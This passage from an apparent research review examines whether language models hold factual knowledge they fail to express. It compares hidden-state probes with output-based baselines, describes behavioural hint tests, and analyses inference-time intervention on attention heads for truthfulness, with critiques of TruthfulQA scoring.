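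The size of the gap therefore depends on how well the researcher questions the model. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a library for measuring uncertainty, and found that it reads the probability of "True" at a position where the model is about to write something else. On 500 MMLU questions, the most likely token at that position was one of the answer letters A to D in 387 cases for Qwen3 4B and in all 500 for Qwen3 14B. For the 4B model, the library's score had an AUROC of 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA, both worse than guessing. Ending the prompt with "The possible answer is (" and comparing the probabilities of A and B there raised the MMLU result by 0.129. A researcher who used the library's score as the baseline could have mistaken a gap caused by the misplaced measurement for hidden knowledge.

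Nothing suggests that Gekhman and colleagues made this mistake. Their P(True) score beat their other baselines throughout, which would be unlikely if the measurement were badly placed. But the models may differ in how likely they are to give the expected reply, and this could contribute to the contrast between Gemma and Llama. It would be worth ruling this out before concluding that Gemma has four times as much hidden knowledge as Llama.

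### Answers ranked first but never sampled

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the list and found that, for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions that had no correct samples and whose reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

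Answer probability shows no such effect and hardly could, because an answer absent from 1,000 samples almost certainly has too low a probability to rank above the answers the model does produce.

A more informative control would be a score that ranks answers at random. The 9% is about one in six of the questions for which the model produced no right answer. A random score would also put the reference answer first one time in six if there were five wrong candidates, but only one time in 101 if there were a hundred. The Volvo question had four wrong candidates, while a question about an obscure person's spouse could easily produce many more. A breakdown by the number of distinct candidates would show how remarkable the result is. The result is more impressive because the probe was trained on right answers that the model itself preferred, which should have biased it against answers the model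 never gives.

### Choosing among 1,000 answers

If the probe ranks answers better than the output does, it should help to choose among them. Gekhman and colleagues let several methods pick one answer from the samples, much as Orgad and colleagues had done with 30 samples per question. The percentage of questions answered correctly was:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
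|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%, but beat choosing the most probable answer by only 1.4 points. The comparison doesn't include P(True), the strongest output baseline, so it doesn't show whether the probe chooses better than P(True).

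Gemma has the largest gap in K but gained only one point over greedy decoding. The two measures can differ because K weights every pair equally, including those far down the list, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. A 57% gap in K therefore doesn't mean the model could answer 57% more questions.

In the last row, the samples included a right answer for about 44% of questions, and the probe picked one for about 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the answers it missed were lucky guesses that the model lacked the knowledge to recognise as correct. They are more interested in the row above, where adding the reference answer raised accuracy to 32.0%. They think drawing more samples can't produce this gain, because models practically never generate the reference answers that account for it.

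### A stronger output baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) largely answered no to the question in their title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* They tested 12 models from five families, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Three test knowledge (MMLU, and the school-level science sets ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), and the fourth is TruthfulQA. Their internal score used the mean-difference direction between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, estimated from 50 labelled questions.

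They compared this direction with two ways of getting an answer from the output. In cloze scoring, the model sees only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answers as continuations. In lettered scoring, the model sees all the options labeled with letters, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters.

The direction did better than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark. It scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best lettered baseline in all 36, and its AUROC was also lower than the output's in every model. A logistic regression probe did about as well as the direction, so the simplicity of the method doesn't explain the gap. Even with 200 labelled questions, the direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these benchmarks the direction reads out a decision that the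 model already expresses.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the same kind of direction on five models, but compared it only with length-normalised cloze scoring. Using the direction instead raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 48% to 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 46% to 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. They took such gains to mean that generation discards information about correctness. But cloze scoring measures how likely the model is to write an exact string, so it can penalise a right answer for odd phrasing. Lettered scoring avoids this problem. The direction's 36 losses to lettered scoring suggest that much of the information only seemed lost because of how the researchers scored the output.

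Lettered scoring also has the advantage of letting the model compare the options. In the five-model experiments, the direction scored each answer separately, as P(True) does. The 36 comparisons that the direction lost show that a simple readout of separate answers extracts less information than the model's own comparison. The hidden states can't hold less information than the output, since the model computes the letter probabilities from them.

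The method also failed on free-form answers. Armstrong and colleagues had models generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and chose among them using a direction calibrated on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding, while perfect selection among the five answers would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short exam answers and longer replies. The probe in the Volvo study was trained on the same kind of answer it later ranked, which may be why it did better.

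### TruthfulQA as an exception

On TruthfulQA, the direction scored higher than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen 2.5 14B. Li and colleagues found their gap on this benchmark, but results on the other three suggest that it is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary factual questions.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated a direction from the answers without the questions, and it kept 96% of the original accuracy. Many answers in TruthfulQA are complete claims, such as "If you smash a mirror, nothing in particular happens", which one can judge without seeing the question. The answer-only direction also worked on separate true and false statements with no further training. They infer that most of the advantage comes from whether the answer text is true in itself, which the outputs of larger models also come to reflect. The evidence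 for this trend with model size is thin, since the gap closed in only one model.

The stylistic cues that Namjoo and colleagues found in the benchmark's answers could explain part of the result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trains probes on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TruthfulQA question and notes that each pair shares a topic and difficulty, but the two answers can still differ in style. Transfer to separate statements makes it unlikely that style explains the whole result, but doesn't show how much of it style explains.

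### How far the two studies conflict

The headlines of the two studies contradict each other more than their results do:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure facts, with about 21% answered correctly by greedy decoding | Science and exam questions, plus TruthfulQA |
| Candidate answers | The model's own samples and the reference answer | The options in the benchmark |
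| Labelled questions for the internal score | About 2,000 | 50, or 200 in a further test |
| Strongest output baseline | P(True), one answer at a time | Letters, with all options visible |
| Internal score against that baseline | Ahead in 12 of 12 comparisons | Behind in 36 of 36, but ahead on TruthfulQA for 11 of 12 models |

Both papers found that hidden states usually rank answers better than the model's probability of writing them. Both also found that a model's output is much more informative when the model judges answers instead of producing them. Their results differ on whether hidden states still have an advantage over those judgements, but the papers used different questions and different kinds of judgement.

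The obscurity of the facts may matter. On a common exam question, a model that has the relevant knowledge can probably use it to choose a letter, but knowledge of an obscure fact may be strong enough to influence a hidden state and still too weak to determine the answer. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) similarly found that linear models trained on hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

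Estimating a statistic is not the same as knowing it, though. A hidden state for a region might reflect how urban or wealthy it is, and a linear model could use that to predict unemployment even if the language model had never seen the unemployment figure. *Revealing economic facts* also reports that training on other statistics, without any labels for the target statistic, gave better estimates than the written answers. Those estimates can't come from fitting the target's labels, but they could still come from related facts.

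Running each study with the other's baseline would test the disagreement more directly. K is a share of pairs, so a researcher could show the model each pair from the obscure questions as options A and B and count how often it picks the right answer. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel any preference for a letter. If the model matched the probe, only methods that score answers one at a time would miss the knowledge. If the probe still did better, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger. Larger models would be worth testing too, because Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 9 billion parameters to limit computation.

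### Combining hidden states with the output

A score based on hidden states can perform worse than one based on the output and still add useful information if it makes different mistakes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this by predicting whether responses from Qwen and Llama models were wrong. It added hidden states to a baseline that already combined several kinds of information from the output, much as Hewitt and colleagues recommend.

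On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice met the stricter requirement that the lower end of its confidence interval exceed 0.02.

The hidden states alone did better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but they added less to the output baseline. For Qwen, that baseline was already close to the maximum, and knowing which identifier a response mentioned was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.983. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the information in the output.

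## Behavioural tests of knowledge that a model fails to express

Behavioural tests use only prompts and replies, so there is no probe that could learn the answers from labels. Researchers first find a question that a model fails to answer. They then ask it again with a list of options or a hint, and see whether the model succeeds. The options and the hint carry some information about the right answer, so researchers have to control for that.

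### Words that a model recognises but cannot name

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by giving them definitions and asking for the word each one defined. The test covered 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. A language model had paraphrased the definitions so that the tested models could not just match a dictionary entry. It had also listed the synonyms that should count as correct.

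Each model had 21 attempts at a word, one with greedy decoding and 20 with sampling, and failed only if none was correct. Failure rates ranged from 15% to 29% in English and from 57% to 72% in Chinese. Xia and colleagues deliberately chose hard words, so these rates do not apply to ordinary vocabulary.

The models then had to pick the missing word from four options, shown in four orders. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in at most one. Among the failures, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

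A model can pass such a test by choosing whichever option fits the definition best. To see how often this happens, the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible decoy. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28 to 41% of cases. With the right word restored, they chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so inference from the definition probably explains only part of the result.

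The ratios also depend on how strict the test is. They fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese when the wrong options were harder and the model also had to define the word correctly. In Chinese, unrecognised words became the majority when a word was counted as unrecognised if the model failed either test or gave an ambiguous result.

### Supplying the first letter

A hint is a better test than a list of options because the model still has to produce the word. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B was given a definition of the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but picked "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When told that the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples. It never produced that word in 20 more samples without the hint, or after a wrong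 letter.

The same procedure covered 5,178 failures, counting each model's failure on a word separately. In Chinese, the hint was the word's first character. The share of words that the models then produced was:

| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

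The retry is the right comparison because some words that a model misses 21 times will turn up by chance in the next 20 samples. Compared with the retry, the correct hint added about 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages. A wrong hint made models produce the word less often than the retry did, so they were responding to the particular letter and not just to another turn of conversation.

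Ambiguity in the definitions, which the letter could resolve by showing which of several good answers was wanted, explains little of the gain. Three annotators judged that only 330 of 640 English definitions singled out one word, but the hint added 50.5 points on those and 50.1 on the rest. With the correct letter, models also recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise in the multiple-choice test, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. The test is therefore a poor way to separate words a model knows from words it doesn't.

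Asking the models about their own state would not have revealed any of this. When told that "isolationism" was wrong, Qwen replied that it did not know the word. Across models, reports of knowing a word but being unable to retrieve it were about as likely for recognised failures as for unrecognised ones (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50).

### Retrieval or constrained search

The letter may help a model retrieve a word it had almost retrieved from the definition alone, or the model may search for any real word that starts with that letter and fits the definition. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

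Four models given the first letter of an invented word never produced that word in 1,600 English trials and produced it once in 1,596 Chinese trials. This shows that the models do not assemble arbitrary strings from the hint, but they could still be searching through real words that fit it. When given the first letter of a decoy, they produced the decoy in 14 to 21% of English cases. They produced the true word two to three times as often when given its first letter.

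The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from comparing true words with decoys that fit the definition equally well. In English, the letter recovered 62% of the true words and 33% of the decoys. But the comparison uses only 44 source words, and the interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, there was practically no difference.

A calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the model gives "unilateralism" a probability of 0.5%, and all other words beginning with "u" another 0.5%. The word then has a 90% chance of not appearing in 21 attempts. If the hint only rules out other initial letters, the probability rises to 50%, and 20 samples will almost certainly contain the word. The model must still have connected the word with the definition, so this is knowledge of a kind. However, the output probabilities already reflected that knowledge before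 the hint, but too weakly for 21 attempts to reveal it reliably.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a similar idea to 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable replies were right on at least one of these two tasks.

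To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the article. Two questions followed the article's order, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they could not recall 26 to 34% of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for such models is recall, not storage. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures became more common.

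Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four for only 72% of facts. The stricter standard doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. The article's text might also help a model infer a fact it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

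Recall was hardest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and recalled 85% of those. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63% of those. Reversed questions were harder to answer in free form but no harder as multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. This is plausible given their results, but they did not compare prompts with probes on the same facts.

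Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, to control what each model had seen. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and later training on other facts impaired verification less than production. After training on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Recognising an answer may therefore show only that a model has encountered it, not that the model currently treats it as the right one.

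### Recovering facts by reasoning

A model can also give itself hints by reasoning before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on mostly simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 samples was correct. Reasoning raised the share of questions solved by all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on one set. Reasoning may therefore let a model produce some correct answers that it never samples when it replies directly.

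Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one question set and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. Writing the sentence once helped less. On the first set, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

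Related facts helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers took the facts from that reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model then answered correctly, whereas with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, such facts worked better than filler.

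Hints that a model gives itself can also mislead it. On the first set, 41% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, against 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with only true ones, and took a slope below 1 (0.84 and 0.86) as evidence of harm. Sampling noise weakens this evidence, because noise in the rates with only true facts flattens the slope even if false facts have no effect.

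### Errors at the first token

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities, at the point where a model begins a wrong answer, of all tokens that could start an accepted form of the right answer. In nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, this sum was at least 0.2 for 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share generally rose with model size.

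In one of their examples, a model gave the right answer more probability than a competing one but still missed it. The right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its possible first tokens included "Saint" (probability 0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Together these were more probable than "Mos" (0.312), the start of the competing answer, but none was on its own, so greedy decoding chose "Mos". In large chat models, it was more common for one wrong token to be more probable than all the right ones combined.

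The headline range overstates how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a valid first token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to valid ones, made up only 3 to 10% of all errors.

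Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 models factual questions and supplied the first token of the correct answer. They excluded one-token answers, which the hint would have given away. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, while random tokens lowered accuracy. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked the correct token second to fifth, but under a third when that token ranked below the top thousand.

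A token can be a whole word, so this hint may reveal much more than a letter. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct starts with wrong ones matched for answer type and prior probability, and found that models continued the correct starts more confidently. For most of the recovered questions, the models also reached the correct answer in some of their own sampled reasoning. Both results suggest that the hint helped the models use knowledge they already had.

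Sok and colleagues' results also show that cueing can work for facts, although Xia and colleagues had concluded that it works for words but not for facts of the kind they tested. On 300 items covering capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, Xia and colleagues' hint recovered only 2% of the failures that models had recognised, a much smaller effect than Sok and colleagues found. But all four models, regardless of size, failed on about 100 items, which could reflect the format or the 90 multiplications more than forgotten facts.

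### Where the knowledge sits

Behavioural tests can show that a model uses information it holds. Probes alone cannot show this, because they can decode information that the model never uses. A model that writes "unilateralism" when given the definition and one letter has used a connection between the word and its definition. The tests also work on models such as GPT-5, whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect.

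These tests give much less evidence about where in the network the knowledge is. Yeom and colleagues and Sok and colleagues trace many errors to the first token of the answer, which is a position in the output, not a layer. A hint changes the input, so the network computes new hidden states. "Unilateralism" may have been present in a hidden state before the letter was added, or the model may have worked it out from its parameters only afterwards.

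The truth probes described earlier do not settle this either, because they read hidden states after someone has supplied a candidate answer, so they also test recognition. Xia and colleagues note that separating retrieval from search would require reading the target word from the model before it sees the hint. Researchers could try to decode the word at each layer from the definition alone, then check whether the words that decode best are the ones the model later produces when given the letter. The decoding score would also have to predict recovery better than the word's output probability before the hint, since even a probability of 0.5% could explain a large effect.

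## Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention changes the model's hidden states directly, rather than changing the text as a hint does. Li and colleagues devised it to close the gap they had measured between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers. While the model writes, the method adds fixed vectors to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads. If the answers become more truthful, the vectors must act on something that influences the output, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

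### Choosing heads and directions

The method starts with the probes that Li and colleagues trained on each attention head of LLaMA-7B. They rank the 1,024 heads by probe accuracy on validation answers and keep the top K. For each of these heads they choose a unit vector θ, and the mean-difference direction worked best. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.

As the model generates each new token, the method adds ασθ to the output of every chosen head, where α is a strength that all the heads share. If α = 15 and a head has σ = 0.1, its output shifts by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 along θ. A value of −0.05 along θ would become 1.45, and the components at right angles to θ would stay the same. A head with σ = 0.2 would get a shift of 3.

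Li and colleagues tried different values of K and α on 81 questions, a tenth of TruthfulQA. As the intervention grew stronger, the true\*informative score rose and then fell. They chose K = 48, which is under 5% of the heads, and α = 15.

The intervention shifts a head's output by 15 standard deviations, more than seven times the distance between a typical false answer and a typical true one. This estimate assumes that a head's scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, in which case the highest probe accuracy for any head, 83.3%, implies that the two averages are less than two standard deviations apart. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, warn that constant shifts can push a model's internal values outside their range during training. LLaMA-7B tolerated such shifts surprisingly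 well, since moving the same number of heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions hardly changed its behaviour.

### One fixed vector per layer

Let z be the output of one head, and let Q be the matrix that converts z into an update to the residual stream. With the intervention, the attention step of a layer becomes

h_mid = h_old + Σ Q(z + ασθ)

where the sum runs over all heads in the layer, and θ is zero for heads outside the top K. Multiplying out the bracket gives

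h_mid = h_old + Σ Qz + α Σ σQθ

The layer already computes the first two terms. Researchers fix all the numbers in the last term in advance, so it is the same vector for every token and question. Anyone can store it in the model as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds, and the edited model runs at practically the same speed as the original. Li and colleagues released a version of LLaMA 2 7B with the intervention built in.

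The intervention adds the same vector for every question, so it can change how the model responds in general but cannot supply the answer to a particular question. Anything specific to a question has to come from the model or the prompt.

### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested the method under two protocols that differ in how many labelled questions it could use. In the first, they limited it to 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions, to compare it fairly with few-shot prompting, which places example questions and answers before the real question. (Their appendix gives 10% for the few-shot prompt, so prompting may have had more examples.) The results for LLaMA-7B, in per cent, were:

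| Method | Truthful | True\*informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

The intervention raised the true\*informative score by 13 points, to slightly above the 41% that Li and colleagues list for the unmodified 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Few-shot prompting scored higher still. The two methods produced truthful answers about equally often, but practically all the answers from prompting were informative, compared with 89% from the intervention (the second column divided by the first). Using both methods together raised the score only two points above prompting alone.

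The multiple-choice score, which compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed reference answers, hardly changed. So with 41 training questions, the intervention changed what the model wrote but had little effect on how it ranked true answers against false ones.

The second protocol was two-fold cross-validation. Li and colleagues found the heads and directions on half of the questions, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used it for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B with further training to follow instructions:

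| Model | Truthful | True\*informative | Multiple choice | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with intervention | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with intervention | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 3.36 |

The paper's headline result is that Alpaca's score doubled. But the intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The last column measures this as language-modelling loss, averaged over tokens, where lower is better. Vicuna's loss rose by 0.73, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about half (e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). Its share of informative answers also dropped, from about 93% to 84%.

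### Which direction works

Li and colleagues used the same cross-validation to compare directions on LLaMA-7B, and chose the best strength for each one separately:

| Direction | α | True\*informative | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 2.19 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 2.21 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 2.21 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 |

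The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size to the chosen heads makes the model more truthful. The gap between the last two rows fits the earlier argument that a direction can be good for classifying without being good for editing. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers.

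Choosing which heads to shift also mattered. Shifting all 1,024 heads along their mean-difference directions gave a best score of 35.4, seven points lower than shifting only the selected heads.

These scores vary between runs. For the mean-difference direction, the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs, which is probably a fraction and so equals about five percentage points. The appendix includes a complete set of answers from one run, which works out to about 51%, well above the average of 42.3%. The improvement over the original model is much too large to be noise, but a difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

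### Other question sets

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to three other datasets without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

The first two figures are the share of questions on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false answer that GPT-4 supplied and made as plausible as possible. The model did not have to write an answer itself. Guessing would give 50%, so on Natural Questions the intervention moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it. MMLU offers the best evidence of transfer, because its exam questions have little to do with popular misconceptions.

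### The answers that changed

The printed answers show that a higher truthfulness score can come from quite different kinds of changes. Among 22 questions about superstitions, eight answers changed from false to true and none from true to false. The original model's answer was that walking under a ladder brings bad luck, and the edited model's answer was that nothing happens. On these questions, the intervention seems to have brought out something the model already knew.

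Another 23 questions describe a person who shares a first name with someone more famous, and ask for the surname. Li and colleagues list eight of these answers as changing from false to true, but none of the eight new answers names the right person. When asked for an actor called Donald, the original model answered "Donald Trump" instead of Donald Sutherland. The edited model wrote that Trump is a businessman, television personality, author and politician, which is true but doesn't answer the question. In another case, where the right answer was Bill Haslam, "Bill Gates" became "I have no comment". A third new answer was only "Jennifer".

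Some of the scoring is wrong. One answer listed as newly true states that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, although both composers worked in Vienna in the 1780s. The intervention also made some correct answers wrong. For a question describing a federal state on the Gulf, the original model answered the United Arab Emirates and the edited model answered the United States.

Refusals also explain part of the gain. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, along with an example of such a reply. Li and colleagues found that these replies became more common as α increased. A vector that only made the model follow this instruction more strictly would raise its truthfulness score. But in the run with printed answers, uninformative answers rose by only 3.4 percentage points, while truthful ones rose by 22.9, so most of the improvement at that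 strength came from answers the judge rated informative.

### What TruthfulQA rewards

TurnTrout advised researchers to stop using the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because of the loophole described earlier. That criticism has little bearing on these results, because Li and colleagues used the original scoring, in which the model never sees the options together.

Differences in style are a bigger problem, because the intervention learns its directions from the benchmark's answers. A mean difference cancels out only those properties that are equally common in both groups, and Namjoo and colleagues found opening negations in 25% of true answers but only 6% of false ones. If opening with a negation shifts a head's average output by a vector n, the mean difference contains 0.25n − 0.06n = 0.19n, and the intervention multiplies this along with everything else. (Namjoo and colleagues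 analysed the later two-option version, so the proportions may differ somewhat in the full set of answers.)

A push towards denial would also score well on the test, since the correct answer to a question about a misconception is usually a denial. Training on the benchmark therefore instils the same bias that raises scores on it. It is also the only benchmark on which Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction in the hidden states beat the best way of reading the model's output.

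A habit of denying things can't fully explain the improvement, because the edited model still wrote that humans landed on the Moon and that Barack Obama was born in the United States, and such a habit would not help on MMLU. One could measure how much style contributes by learning the directions from the 476 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues selected, in which surface features barely help to identify the true answer. If the improvement remained, style would be an unlikely explanation.

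The scores are somewhat uncertain because the automatic judge disagreed with people on 4–10% of answers when Lin and colleagues tested it. Errors of that size cannot account for a doubling of Alpaca's score, but they could affect comparisons between methods whose scores are a few points apart, especially if one method produces more of the true but irrelevant sentences that the judge seems to accept.

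### What a successful intervention shows

The experiments show that the chosen directions influence what the model writes and that the model held some of the information it had failed to express. The added vector contains nothing about ladders, so the statement that nothing happens must have come from the model's own parameters. But few-shot prompting brought out at least as many truthful answers without changing the hidden states. The original model therefore expressed this information less often than it could have, but the information was not hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, which requires that no method using only the output can reveal it.

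The results don't show that the model knew the right answer to every question it stopped getting wrong. On the surname questions, it stopped giving a false answer but didn't give the true one. More cautious answering could produce the same improvement without any gain in knowledge.

These results also do not show that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false verdicts using a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, even though that direction classified truth poorly. The directions in LLaMA-7B might represent caution, literal-mindedness or the tone of a fact-checking website, all of which correlate with true answers in TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice scores fit such an explanation fairly well. If the vector gave truth more weight in the model's choices, it should have improved the ranking of fixed answers about as much as it improved the written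 answers, but it did not.

A more direct test of unexpressed knowledge would use ordinary factual questions that the model gets wrong. Researchers would split the questions by whether a probe ranks the right answer first, then apply the same intervention to both groups. If the intervention lets the information the probe reads affect the output, the model should start producing the right answer mainly on questions where the probe already ranked it first.

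### Intervening only when needed

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to improve the method by making the shift depend on what the model is doing. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, use the probes to monitor each answer as the model writes it. After every token, they average the probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong. If this average p exceeds a threshold β, they delete the last ten tokens and have the model write them again with a shift of strength

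r = p × α

and if p stays below β they do nothing. With β = 0.45 and α = 60, for example, an answer with p = 0.4 continues unchanged, and one with p = 0.7 gets a strength of 42. (These values of α are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because this formula leaves out σ.)

On LLaMA 2 7B Chat, the original intervention raised truthfulness from 66.8% to 94.5% but lowered informativeness from 99.5% to 80.6%. The combined score rose from 66.5 to 76.1. With the monitored version, the model's answers were almost as truthful (93.9%) and more informative (85.8%), for a combined score of 80.6.

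When Cheng and colleagues used one fixed strength but still intervened only on answers that exceeded the threshold, the score was even higher, at 82.1, although multiple-choice accuracy fell. The adjustable strength therefore does not explain the improvement in the score. Without the step back, the score dropped to 62.1, below that of the unmodified model. By the time the probes detect an error, the model has usually already begun a false statement, and steering it towards truth can do little for the rest of the sentence.

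Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, point out a different flaw in the original design. The method measures every head's direction in the unmodified model, but then shifts heads in many layers at once. Shifting an early layer changes the input to all later ones, so the directions measured for those layers may no longer fit. Their method therefore works within a single layer. It edits only the heads whose classifiers flag a problem and looks for the smallest change that would bring most flagged outputs back across the classifier's boundary. Rodríguez and colleagues address the same problem by training the adjustments for all layers together, though they tested this on toxic language, not truthfulness.

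Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn the direction into a permanent change to the model's weights. For a head or a single MLP unit with input h, the edit adds

λ(k·h)v

to the output, where v is the steering direction, k is a direction in the input and λ sets the strength. A stored intervention in the style of Li and colleagues adds the same vector regardless of h, while this edit acts strongly only on inputs to which the component already responds. At equal performance on other tasks, Sun and colleagues report 9.8% better truthfulness than the strongest steering method they compared.

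### Steering as a control problem

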